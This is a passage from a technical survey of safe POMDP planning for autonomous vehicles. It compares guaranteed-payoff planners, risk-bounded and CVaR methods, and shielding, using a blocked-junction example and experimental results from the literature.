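This obstacle is less serious in practice because a planner needs only a lower estimate of F to be safe, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that one is available even when rewards are hidden.

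### G-POMCP

The planner is called G-POMCP, for "guaranteed POMCP". It uses POMCP's search method but also stores the belief support and the needed payoff at each node of the search tree. Whenever POMCP would pick an action, G-POMCP picks only from those that pass the test. This applies inside the tree, in the random simulations beyond its edge, and in the final choice of the car's action.

POMCP represents its belief by a limited number of sampled states, which may not include the hidden car. G-POMCP stores the support separately and updates it without sampling. It finds every state the last action could have led to from the old support, then removes those that do not match the new observation. A hidden car with probability 0.001 stays in the support even if no sample includes it. The search cannot choose GO, even if it estimates that GO is worth 50.

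Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if some policy can guarantee a payoff of at least t from the start, then every run of G-POMCP has a payoff of at least t, however inaccurate the sampled belief is. An inaccurate belief can still make the car choose a poor action from the acceptable ones, which lowers its average payoff. If the belief is exact, the planner's estimate of its expected payoff converges to G(t), the best expected payoff that the guarantee allows, as the simulations become longer and more numerous.

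### What the experiments measured

Chatterjee and colleagues tested G-POMCP on standard problems from the POMDP literature. In RockSample, a robot on a grid chooses which rocks to collect, using an imprecise sensor to judge their value. In Hallway, a robot navigates a grid with walls and traps. In the version whose payoffs they plotted, a trap spins the robot around, which increases the uncertainty about its location.

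In RockSample, the average payoff stayed at about 15.7 for thresholds from 0 to 6, then dropped 28% to 11.3 for thresholds above 6.5. A designer could therefore require a guaranteed payoff of 6 with almost no reduction in the average. In Hallway, the average fell gradually, by 14%, from about 7,137 at a threshold of 0 to about 6,161 at 5,150. The Hallway averages come from as few as 20 runs per threshold, compared with at least 100 for RockSample.

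They also measured computing time on a six-core desktop processor, with a search horizon of up to 1,000 steps. Tiger, the smallest of the three problems, is a version of the problem with the tiger behind a door.

| Problem | States | Observations | Computing F in advance | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 7 | 6 | Under 0.001 s | Under 0.009 s |
| RockSample | 10,207 | 168 | 184 s | 0.816 s |
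| Hallway | 2,039 | 18 | 2.02 s | 1.308 s |

None of these is a driving task. The golf-cart planner of Bai and colleagues made a decision every 0.33 seconds, while G-POMCP took about two and a half times as long on RockSample and four times as long on Hallway. A car at 50 km/h would travel 11 metres between decisions at the RockSample rate and 18 metres at the Hallway rate. The G-POMCP times are averages, and a car also has to cope with the slowest decisions.

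A driving planner could probably avoid much of that time, because it does not need to search 1,000 steps ahead. A shorter search would not weaken the guarantee, since F already accounts for everything that could happen later. The advance computation is harder to shorten. It needs a finite list of belief supports, and no such list exists for a road where cars and pedestrians can be at any position and move at any speed.

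### Batteries that never run out

Petr Novotný, one of the five authors, later applied a similar method to electric vehicles. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) describes FiPOMDP, a planner that must reach a goal at low cost without running out of charge. The battery level replaces the needed payoff. For each support and each action, a program computes the lowest charge at which the vehicle can take that action without risking running out later. FiPOMDP then adds a filter to POMCP, called a shield, that blocks an action when the charge is below this minimum.

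The vehicle measures its own charge, so the program does not need a separate state for each battery level. Adding those states would multiply the size of the model by the battery's capacity.

Hidden states make the computation harder. In one example from Ajdarów and colleagues, the agent reaches one of two places that look alike. Each place has a safe action, but the two actions differ and the agent can't tell which one it needs. A program that checked each place separately would wrongly classify the agent as safe, so Ajdarów and colleagues repeatedly search for such traps and remove them before they compute the final charge levels.

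They tested FiPOMDP on an underwater vehicle that drifts with the current and on an electric car choosing a route through Manhattan. The last two columns give the percentage of 100 runs in which the vehicle ran out of charge.

| Problem | States | Computing the shield | Time per decision | Ran out: FiPOMDP | Ran out: plain POMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater, 8 × 8 grid | 64 | 11 s | 3.2 s | 0% | 39% |
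| Underwater, 20 × 20 grid | 400 | 494 s | 34 s | 0% | 94% |
| Manhattan | 22,434 | 65 s | 13 s | 0% | 1% |

The Manhattan model was the largest, with 22,434 states, but the underwater vehicle model took more than seven times as long with only 400. This is probably because the underwater vehicle's own position is uncertain, while the Manhattan car's intersection is always known and only the level of traffic is hidden. The difference suggests that the number of states is a poor guide to whether a guarantee can be computed in a practical amount of time.

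Decisions took much too long for driving, but the shield did not cause the delay. Without a shield, POMCP took 29 seconds per decision on the large underwater grid and slightly longer than FiPOMDP in Manhattan. Both planners were written in Python. Checking actions against a table adds little time to a search, so a faster search should remain fast with the guarantee in place.

In Manhattan, plain POMCP reached its goal within the time limit in 56% of runs, compared with 50% for FiPOMDP. Ajdarów and colleagues attribute the difference to a quick route that FiPOMDP has to avoid because it carries a small risk of running out. This is plausible, but with 100 runs per planner, a six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

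### Continuous positions and actions

The newest work does not need a finite list. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program called Verena for problems in which positions, speeds and control commands can be any real number. Such problems may have infinitely many supports, so Verena searches for a few variables that capture what the controller has to remember, and uses a formula to describe which true states are possible for each combination of their values.

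Their example is a robot moving towards a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. On the way it passes a beacon that reports the robot's height, but the reading is off by exactly 1, and the robot never learns whether the reading is too high or too low. A reading of 1.5 means a true height of either 0.5 or 2.5, and both line up with a door. So the robot only has to remember the reading, adjust it for its own movements, and steer until the adjusted reading equals 1.5. Unlike the car at the junction, which gets its guarantee by finding out whether the road is clear, the robot is safe without learning its true height, because the same steering takes it through a door in both cases.

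Verena finds such strategies automatically. It first explores short runs to determine which values are worth remembering, then solves a game against an adversary over those values. Pan and colleagues tested it on 30 problems in drone flight, robot navigation, the descent of a lander, and the control of network traffic. It solved 29, either finding a safe strategy or proving that none exists. The median time was 15.6 seconds and the longest was 218 seconds.

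A proof that no safe strategy exists is useful to a designer because it shows that the car needs a better sensor, a lower speed or a weaker requirement, and that better planning cannot help.

Verena guarantees safety but does not maximise expected payoff, and the GPO problem requires both. Its model has no probabilities, the current version handles only linear formulas, and the tests included no driving task. Its description of the safe situations could in principle filter actions for a planner like G-POMCP, which would then choose the best of the safe ones.

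### Other kinds of worst case

Several recent papers use the same fact about belief supports for other purposes. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) uses it to find policies that satisfy, with probability one, rules about the order and repetition of events. In *R2PS* (2025), pursuers who have lost sight of a target track every position where it could be and judge each move by the worst position the target could reach next.

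"Worst case" can also mean the worst model instead of the worst run. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how far a sensor's error rates can drift before a policy's expected payoff falls below a limit, for models with tens of thousands of states. The expected payoff is an average over runs, so a policy that passes this analysis may still crash on some of them.

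Other researchers get closer to real-time speeds by giving up certainty. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) describes a controller that ran in real time on a space-robotics platform, with guarantees that hold with a stated probability over a limited period. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) does the slow computation in advance. Its method queries DESPOT for the action it would choose after each of many histories, then condenses the results into a small controller. A model checker, a program that analyses all possible behaviour of a system, then calculates the controller's probability of staying safe. If this is too low, the method uses the failures to choose further queries. The finished controller needs only a constant-time update at each step, so it could easily run fast enough for a car. But the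 designer has to set the required probability of safety below 1, and the controller may fail on some runs.

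## Accepting a small stated probability of failure

The blocked junction has a policy with no risk only because LOOK never makes a mistake and GAP never causes a crash. Suppose instead that LOOK, like a real sensor, sometimes misses an approaching car, say one time in a hundred. After a report that the road is clear, the probability of a hidden car falls from 0.1 to about 0.001, but the hidden car stays in the belief support. If GAP can also occasionally cause a crash, every way of crossing risks one, and no policy can guarantee a payoff of 5. If a crash has a negative payoff and the threshold is 0, the only policy that meets the threshold is to wait forever.

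Driving researchers run into the same difficulty. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes planners that allow for every position a hidden road user could reach as safe but too cautious, because they overestimate the danger. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025) note in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that demanding zero risk at every step can leave a controller with no permitted action.

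### Bounding the probability of a low payoff

The 2018 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues relaxes the guarantee by adding a risk bound, α. A policy σ now qualifies if

P(payoff(σ) < t) ≤ α

and the planner looks for the qualifying policy with the highest expected payoff. One of the paper's motivating examples is a self-driving car that must rarely come closer to another car than a set distance.

The paper compares two gambles. The first pays 10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 100. The second pays 100 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 99. A planner that maximises expected payoff picks the first, even though it pays nothing 99% of the time. If the planner must instead get a payoff of at least t = 100 with a probability of failure no greater than α = 0.01, only the second gamble qualifies.

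In the junction example, a crash again has a payoff of 0, with t = 5 and α = 0.05. A run fails if the car crashes or takes more than four steps to cross. GO fails with probability 0.1, which is above α, so it doesn't qualify. The best deterministic policy tries GAP once and chooses GO if that doesn't work. Its expected payoff is 30 + 0.4 × 1/2 × 45 = 39, and it crashes with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

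A policy that tosses a coin can do better. On heads the car chooses GO, and on tails it follows the zero-risk policy of trying GAP twice and then using LOOK. The expected payoff is (45 + 37)/2 = 41, and the risk is (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05, exactly the bound. (The true optimum is about 41.03. It chooses GO 47% of the time and otherwise tries GAP three times before GO.)

### Four constraints that are easy to confuse

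Researchers limit risk in several ways, and a policy can satisfy one limit while breaking another.

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Bound on the probability of a low payoff | P(payoff < t) ≤ α |
| Chance constraint | P(the run enters a bad state within N steps) ≤ α |
| Constrained POMDP | E[c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + …] ≤ ĉ |
| Conditional value at risk | CVaR_α(loss) ≤ d |

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of ever entering any state the designer lists as bad, such as a collision. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) call this probability the execution risk in *RAO*. A *constrained POMDP* gives each step a cost cᵢ, separate from its reward, and limits the expected total cost to ĉ.

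*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Its general definition also covers losses that take only a few values:

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of { w + (1/α) · E[max(X − w, 0)] }

The junction policies show how these limits can give different results. Since the junction example uses payoffs instead of losses, the last column gives the average payoff in the worst 5% of runs.

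| Policy | Expected payoff | P(payoff < 5) | P(crash) | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 41 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| GAP, then GO | 39 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 5 |
| GAP until it works | 37.5 | 0.026 | 0 | 4.25 |
| GAP twice, then LOOK | 37 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |

Repeating GAP never causes a crash, so it satisfies any chance constraint on crashes. It still breaks a 2% bound on low payoffs, because four failures in a row happen more than 2% of the time. A designer who requires the worst 5% of runs to average at least 5 (the CVaR column) would accept the policy that crashes in 4% of runs and reject the one that never crashes. This happens because CVaR depends on the payoffs the designer has set, and in this model a crash is only slightly worse than a very long wait.

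On a long drive, the two constraints can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a crash comes late enough that the total payoff still passes the threshold, a bound on low payoffs doesn't count it as a failure, but a chance constraint does.

An expected-cost limit lets frequency and severity offset each other. Suppose policy A has a 4% chance of a serious crash with a cost of 100, and policy B has a 10% chance of a bump with a cost of 10. Their expected costs are 4 and 1, so a limit of 2 allows only B, while a 5% bound on the probability of any collision allows only A. The CVaR at α = 0.05 is 80 for A and 10 for B, so a CVaR limit of 50 would also allow only B.

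*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes a driving planner that uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) to discourage both frequent and severe violations of a safe distance. The planner samples several possible futures, measures how far each falls short of that distance, and penalises the average of the worst shortfalls. A chance constraint would treat a violation of one centimetre the same as one of two metres.

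### Should a car toss a coin?

The coin toss at the junction raises the expected payoff from 39 to 41, but part of that gain comes from taking more risk (0.05 instead of 0.04). At a risk of 0.04, using a biased coin to choose GO 40% of the time gives 40.2. Randomising without added risk therefore adds 1.2, or about 3%.

A deterministic policy has to take a risky option entirely or not at all, so it may leave most of its risk allowance unused. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the best deterministic policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best randomised one.

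The objection is that once the coin has come up heads, the car takes a 10% risk of a crash even though a safe alternative is available. The 5% figure was true only before the toss. A passenger would not find it reassuring, although it correctly predicts the crash rate of a large fleet.

Requiring a deterministic policy doesn't solve this, because GAP-then-GO is deterministic and also takes a 10% risk whenever its first attempt fails. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, trace the problem to the constraint itself. In their example, a rover chooses between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause damage with a cost of 10. The designer limits the expected cost to 5. The rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time.

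If the sensor reports rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. The optimal policy still enters it, because the expected cost after the opposite report is only 2, and the average of 5 is within the limit. So half the time, the rover enters a tunnel whose expected cost is above the limit, even though it could take the smooth one. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

Their remedy is to apply the limit again at every point the agent can reach:

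expected cost so far + γᵗ · expected cost still to come ≤ ĉ

If at least one policy satisfies this rule, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the planner no longer needs to choose actions at random. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) discusses a related approach, anytime constraints, which forbid an agent from exceeding its budget at any time during a run.

The stricter rule applies the limit afresh at every decision, so it can forbid all risk even when the limit is above zero. Suppose a crash at the junction has a cost of 1, without discounting, and the limit is 0.05. GO is the only risky action, and its expected cost is 0.1 whenever the car chooses it, so the rule excludes both the coin toss and GAP-then-GO. The best remaining policy is to repeat GAP, which never leads to a crash and is worth 37.5.

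I would not defend the coin toss for a car at this junction, because a 3% higher payoff is a poor reason to expose someone to a 10% risk that the car could avoid.

### Searching with a risk bound

RAO*, the algorithm of Santana and colleagues, searches the belief tree for the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint. To save time, it discards a branch when even an optimistic estimate of its risk is too high. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* adapts the method to driving. It prepares a library of manoeuvres and their probabilities in advance, so the car only has to look up sequences while driving. According to *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), an earlier application to self-driving cars assumed that the probabilities of other vehicles' actions were known.

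If the search has to stop early, optimistic risk estimates can lead it to return a policy that exceeds the risk bound. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with a bound of 2/3. RAO* stops before exploring part of the tree, counts the risk there as zero, and returns a policy with an estimated risk of 1/4. The actual risk of any deterministic policy that makes the same choice is 3/4. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) also warns that RAO* can fail to prune an action that violates the constraint.

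The planner in the 2018 paper, RAMCP (for "risk-aware POMCP"), makes the opposite assumption and counts everything unexplored as a failure. It runs POMCP simulations as usual. When a simulated run reaches the payoff threshold, RAMCP copies that run's history of actions and observations into a second tree, the *explicit tree*, where it computes beliefs and probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

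Each history h in this tree has an upper bound on risk, U(h). The bound is 0 at the end of a successful history and 1 for any history outside the tree. RAMCP works backwards:

U(h, a) = 1 − Σ_z P(z | h, a) · (1 − U(h, a, z))

U(h) = minₐ U(h, a)

At the junction, the bound starts at 1. If a simulation finds a successful GAP, the bound drops to 0.4, since the other 40% is still unexplored. If another simulation fails at GAP and then crosses safely with GO, the bound drops to 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.04. If the search also finds that LOOK leads to a safe crossing whatever it reveals, the bound reaches 0. Stopping early can therefore make the planner overestimate the risk, but not underestimate it.

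RAMCP then solves a *linear program*, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Its variables determine how often the policy takes each action after each history. If the only choices at the junction were GO, with probability x, and the zero-risk policy, the program would be

maximise 45x + 37(1 − x), subject to 0.1x ≤ 0.05

and the answer would be x = 1/2, the coin toss. For histories that the explicit tree doesn't cover, the program uses POMCP's payoff estimates but still counts the risk as 1.

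RAMCP draws an action from the resulting probabilities and carries it out. After the next observation, it updates the needed payoff as in G-POMCP and replaces α with the risk that the linear program assigned to that branch. If the draw at the junction selects the zero-risk policy, the remaining allowance is zero. A planner that instead drew again with the same probabilities after every failed GAP would crash with probability 0.0625, since r = 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 × r, even though each draw meets the 5% bound.

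Sometimes the search finds no policy whose upper bound on risk, U, is within α. RAMCP then chooses the action with the lowest upper bound and keeps minimising risk from there on. By default it doesn't report the failure, but it can, because it can detect when U exceeds α. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the probability of missing the threshold is at most the larger of α and the value of U at the root after the first search. A car could check this bound before setting off and stay parked if it is too high.

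### What RAMCP achieved

Chatterjee and colleagues tested RAMCP on versions of Hallway in which the robot encounters tasks that may bring a reward or a penalty. They gave it five seconds to plan the first action and a tenth of a second for each later one, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs per setting.

| Problem | Risk bound | Expected payoff, randomised | Expected payoff, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
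| Larger Hallway (67,584 states) | 0.41 | 1166.8 | 645.0 |
| Smaller Hallway (7,680 states) | 0.30 | 695.81 | 107.49 |

The randomised policy earned 1.8 times as much on the larger problem and 6.5 times as much on the smaller one. These gains are much larger than the 3% at the junction, but the risk bounds of 30% and 41% are far too loose for driving. The paper doesn't report a comparison at bounds such as one in a million.

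Tightening the bound generally lowered the average payoff, with exceptions mainly on the larger problems, where the search ran out of time. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the timeouts to slow exact belief updates in the explicit tree. Replacing these updates with samples would speed up the search but weaken the guarantee. A tighter bound also makes the search harder, because RAMCP must find successful histories with a total probability of at least 1 − α before it can certify a policy. That minimum is 59% for α = 0.41 and 99.9999% for an α of one in a million.

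Later work has mostly improved search in fully observed models. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) presents the learning algorithm RAlph and leaves its extension to POMDPs to future work. *Threshold UCT* (2024) limits expected cost, and its tree search estimates the whole trade-off curve between reward and cost instead of a single value. At the junction, the corresponding curve for risk rises from a reward of 37 at zero risk to 37.56 at a risk of 0.0064 and 45 at a risk of 0.1.

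### Risk-averse planners from 2025 and 2026

Chang and colleagues tested their controller on simulated encounters between a car and pedestrians. The controller checks the driving program's commands against samples of where the car and the pedestrian might be. It normally uses a relatively permissive safety filter, but it can switch to a stricter one based on CVaR when the safety margin falls short of a required value δ in too many of the last W steps.

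The permitted number of bad steps, M, depends on how bad they can be. If μ is the fraction of the safety margin that carries over from one step to the next, the largest permitted shortfall is

ν = δ · μᴹ(1 − μᵂ⁻ᴹ)/(1 − μᴹ)

With μ = 0.9 and a window of ten steps, ν is 2.4δ if two steps may be bad but only 0.59δ if five may be, so the car is allowed a few large lapses or more small ones.

In the hardest scenario, the pedestrian's detected position was uncertain by 5 metres. The controller avoided a collision in 94–96% of 300 trials and returned closer to its path than the alternatives did. A collision rate of 4–6% is high even for a deliberately difficult scene, and 300 trials would be far too few to confirm a risk of one in 10,000.

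*Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Li, Liu and Chen, 2026) uses joint chance constraints, which limit the probability that at least one of several safety conditions fails. Its planner predicts both the manoeuvres and detailed movements of surrounding vehicles. The paper compares the planner with a rule-based driver in highway and city scenes.

Two other recent methods are closer to the POMDP planners described earlier, but neither was tested on driving. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies CVaR at every step, giving weight only to the worst fraction α of the beliefs that might follow each action. With α = 0.1, this reduced the risk measure by 17–51% on two standard problems, a game of tag and a navigation task with unreliable position readings. The planners had four seconds per decision.

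*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) instead applies CVaR to the current belief. The planner judges each action by the worst fraction of states the car might be in now, then averages over the future as usual. An ordinary POMDP planner can do this with only a change to its cost calculation. This approach also avoids a weakness of the iterated method, whose theoretical error bound grows by a factor of 1/α per step, or ten billion over ten steps when α = 0.1.

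In one test, stepping into a danger zone gained 10 with probability 0.9 and lost 90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so a planner that maximises expected payoff gains nothing by staying out. It spent 4.03 steps per run in the danger zones, compared with 0.04 for the version with CVaR. In another test, a robot had to push an object to a goal past an obstacle. CVaR reduced collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per run, but the robot reached its goal in only 33% of runs instead of 64%. The iterated version of CVaR had 2.18 collisions per run and reached the goal in 71% of runs, so neither version of CVaR was better on both measures.

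For a rare crash of fixed severity, applying CVaR to the current belief works like a larger crash penalty, so it doesn't remove the gamble at the junction. With a penalty of 1,000, an ordinary planner chooses GO when the probability of a hidden car is below 0.023. If the planner judges GO by the worst 1% of the belief, a hidden car with a probability below 1% counts 100 times as much. The threshold falls to 0.00023, or about 1 in 4,400, and below that the car still pulls out blindly.

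### How small risks add up

If a car takes a risk α on each of n trips, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

and the expected number of failures in a fleet is nα. A car that followed the coin-toss policy at one blocked junction a day would be more likely than not to crash within two weeks. With a bound of one in a million per trip, a fleet that makes a million trips should expect up to one failure.

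The risk adds up much faster when the bound applies to each decision. A 20-minute trip at three decisions a second contains 3,600 decisions. The table assumes that each decision carries the maximum probability of failure the bound allows.

| Risk per decision | Risk per trip | Failures in a million trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 973,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.36% | 3,600 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00036% | 3.6 |

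Real totals should be lower, because most decisions carry almost no risk. The planner also looks ahead over much the same few seconds at successive decisions, so it may count one danger several times. But a planner that maximises expected payoff will take any permitted risk that raises that payoff, so a designer shouldn't rely on real totals being much lower.

A bound on the risk of the whole trip avoids this multiplication and lets the planner take risks where it gains most. Splitting a risk of one in a million per trip equally among the 3,600 decisions would allow each a risk of 1 in 3.6 billion. A planner could instead take no risk on an open road and save the allowance for the few junctions where waiting would cause long delays. To do this well, it would have to plan over the whole trip, but the online planners described here look only seconds ahead. The trip bound would also have to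 shrink as the fleet grows to keep the total number of crashes the same.

These sums depend on the stated risk being correct. Qu and colleagues checked SAFER's predictions and found that, of the moments that its network rated 98% likely to be safe, only 92% passed without a collision in the next three seconds. The real risk was therefore about four times the stated risk, so over many trips there would be about four times as many crashes as predicted.

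Very small risks are also hard to establish from data. The controller of Vahs and colleagues uses *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set a limit that the next error will exceed with probability at most δ. The method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ independent samples, which is 19 for a 5% risk and 999,999 for a risk of one in a million.

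## Forbidding crash states directly

A designer who does not want to assign a payoff to a crash can mark crash states as forbidden instead. The planner then maximises expected payoff using only actions that cannot lead to a crash, now or later, so a high payoff elsewhere cannot make up for a crash.

### Reach-avoid rules

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) write such a rule as two sets of states, REACH and AVOID. A policy satisfies the rule if it reaches a state in REACH with probability one and a state in AVOID with probability zero. At the blocked junction, REACH contains the far side of the road and AVOID contains the crash states.

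Whether any policy can satisfy the rule depends only on the belief support, so a program can sort the supports before the car sets off. If the car can always tell when it has arrived, a simple procedure is enough:

1. List every support that contains no forbidden state.
2. In each support, keep only the actions whose every possible result is still on the list.
3. Drop any support from which the remaining actions cannot lead to the goal.
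4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The supports that remain form the *winning region*. A shield blocks any action that could take the car out of it. At the junction, GO might lead to a crash, so the shield blocks it. LOOK and GAP keep the car in the region, and the planner repeats GAP until it works, which has an expected payoff of 37.5.

The repetition in step 4 catches mistakes made well before a crash. Suppose the car could also roll forward so fast that it could no longer stop before the side road. It has not crashed yet, but every action from there might lead to a crash. The program drops that support, and on the next pass it removes the action of rolling forward.

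This rule avoids several problems of the payoff threshold. It involves no discounting, so it imposes no deadline and counts a crash after an hour as much as a crash in the first second. The planner also doesn't have to track a required payoff. A best policy exists at the junction because the rule requires arrival with probability one, not on every conceivable run, and the probability that GAP fails forever is zero.

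However, a shield cannot make the car reach its destination. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, note that a shielded agent may take any number of steps to reach its goal. At the junction, discounting makes the planner favour earlier arrival.

### Adding a shield to an online planner

Sheng and colleagues added shields to POMCP in four versions, combining two ways of computing the winning region with two ways of applying it.

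*Centralised* shielding computes one winning region for the whole model. *Factored* shielding splits the model into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computes a region for each. In a room without the final goal, the robot's local goal is to leave by an exit that is safe in the next room. Factored shielding is faster because each computation is smaller, but it can reject a safe action if the only safe plan requires going back to the previous room first.

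*Prior pruning* applies the shield only to the robot's next action, before the search starts. *On-the-fly backtracking* also applies it to the actions inside the simulated futures. With prior pruning, the search may rate an action highly because it leads to an unsafe shortcut two steps later, which the shield will block when the robot gets there.

The four versions were tested on nine grid problems, in which a robot had to avoid obstacles, keep its battery charged, or avoid sampling dangerous rocks. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1,000. The table shows averages over ten runs with factored shields for the largest problem of each type.

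| | Obstacle | Refuel | Rocksample |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 82 | 1,081 | 1.2 million |
| Unsafe visits, no shield | 1.9 | 192.1 | 1.9 |
| Unsafe visits, either shield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff, no shield | 974 | −199 | 1,008 |
| Payoff, prior pruning | 939 | −248 | −119 |
| Payoff, on-the-fly backtracking | 964 | 934 | 540 |
| Time per decision, no shield | 0.13 s | 1.54 s | 0.87 s |
| Time per decision, on-the-fly backtracking | 0.28 s | 0.62 s | 1.40 s |

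The 192 unsafe visits in Refuel probably come from a robot stranded with an empty battery, with each later step counted as another visit. In Refuel, on-the-fly backtracking raised the payoff enormously, while prior pruning lowered it slightly. Sheng and colleagues explain that backtracking estimates payoffs from safe simulated futures, whereas prior pruning checks only the next action. In Rocksample, backtracking almost halved the payoff, and prior pruning made it negative. Each decision in Rocksample also took about 60% longer, though Sheng and colleagues call the extra search time negligible.

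Computing the winning regions took a few seconds in most cases. Centralised shielding failed to finish within an hour on three of the nine problems, including the largest versions of Refuel and Rocksample.

The safety results depend on POMCP's sampled beliefs because the shield checks only states that appear in the sample. The experiments used 10,000 samples for the initial belief, so a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be missing about 37% of the time. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for prior pruning, and it should also apply to on-the-fly backtracking, which uses the same sampled beliefs. G-POMCP avoids the risk by updating the belief support exactly. Sheng and colleagues leave driving tests to future work.

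### Splitting the model

Carr and colleagues (2025) also build a shield from parts, for agents that learn by trial and error. On a grid with only 401 states, the program had not finished computing one shield for the whole model after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, while the shield built from parts took 27 minutes. They describe the gain in problem size as two orders of magnitude, but the largest full model whose size they list has 49,235 states, about five times the largest that a single shield could handle.

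Agents without a shield broke the safety rule 3,153 times on average during learning and 1,023 times afterwards, while agents with one never broke it. Shielded agents also succeeded in 95% of runs after training, compared with 40% for unshielded agents. Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are.

*Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) splits the model according to what the agent can see. In its driving example, a car crosses a small grid of streets with traffic lights and one pedestrian. The car sees only the lights straight ahead, and the hidden lights affect how soon it arrives. The safety rule depends only on the pedestrian's relative position and the car's speed, both of which the car observes with lidar and radar.

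A program can therefore solve the safety problem without hidden information. It first leaves out the lights and treats the pedestrian as an adversary who ignores traffic rules. For each situation, it finds the actions that keep the car safe whatever the pedestrian does. It then leaves out the pedestrian and solves a POMDP for the lights, using only the safe actions.

In one version, the car must not speed near the pedestrian. Speeding means going straight on twice in one turn. The safety game had 226 states and took 1.25 seconds to solve, while the POMDP had 26,244 states and took about six minutes. A single model with both the lights and a randomly moving pedestrian had 944,784 states, and the solver did not finish within 28 hours.

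In CARLA, the safety restriction often stopped the car from going straight through a junction, which forced it onto routes where the lights were less certain. The paper does not report how much time this added. The split also requires the car to observe everything that matters for safety, so it would not help at the blocked junction, where the crash depends on a car that the planner cannot observe.

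### Shields that allow some risk

When a shield allows no risk, the planner can combine safe actions freely, but this no longer holds once the designer accepts a small probability of failure. Suppose a car is equally likely to arrive at junction A or junction B, GO leads to a crash 10% of the time at either, and the risk bound is 5%. A policy may choose GO at A or at B, since each choice contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, but it may not choose GO at both. A shield that permits GO at both junctions can therefore break the bound, while one that permits it at only one junction blocks an acceptable policy.

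*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield for probabilistic safety cannot in general both prevent every unsafe policy and permit every safe one, as classical shields are guaranteed to do. It also constructs shields that keep the safety guarantee.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that tracks a risk allowance. The agent chooses an action together with an allowance for each state that might follow, and the shield makes these choices fit within the current allowance. This keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below the designer's bound.

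*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from recorded data. The method estimates a range for each transition probability and permits an action only if its risk stays below a limit under the worst values in those ranges. The risk estimates hold with a stated confidence. They assume that the agent acts as safely as possible after the action, so an agent that takes the maximum permitted risk at every step can exceed the limit over a whole run. All three papers cover fully observed models, so their shields would not apply directly when a car is hidden.

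### Hard constraints outside the learner

Research on driving usually enforces safety in a separate layer. One practical reason, according to Vahs and colleagues, is that a single tree search has to compromise between safety, which often requires frequent control updates, and good performance, which benefits from longer plans with coarser steps.

The 2016 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which showed that rare accidents make the payoff too noisy to learn from, divides the driving program in two. A neural network learns what the paper calls Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle. Each label specifies whether the car should give way to that vehicle, go first, or keep its distance. A conventional planner then turns the Desires into a trajectory of ten points, a tenth of a second apart.

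The planner treats the Desires as preferences. If the label is "give way", for example, it penalises a trajectory that reaches the crossing point less than half a second after the other vehicle. Separate hard constraints require the trajectory to stay on the road and not come close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time, so the planner will not carry out a dangerous Desire from the network.

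These constraints cover only the next second. At the 16 metres per second used in the paper's example, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs two seconds to stop, so a trajectory can satisfy every constraint and still lead to an unavoidable crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the design to a double merge, where vehicles from two roads have to swap sides in dense traffic. They call this a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software and data. They report no collision or completion rates, so it is unknown how much the constraints hinder progress.

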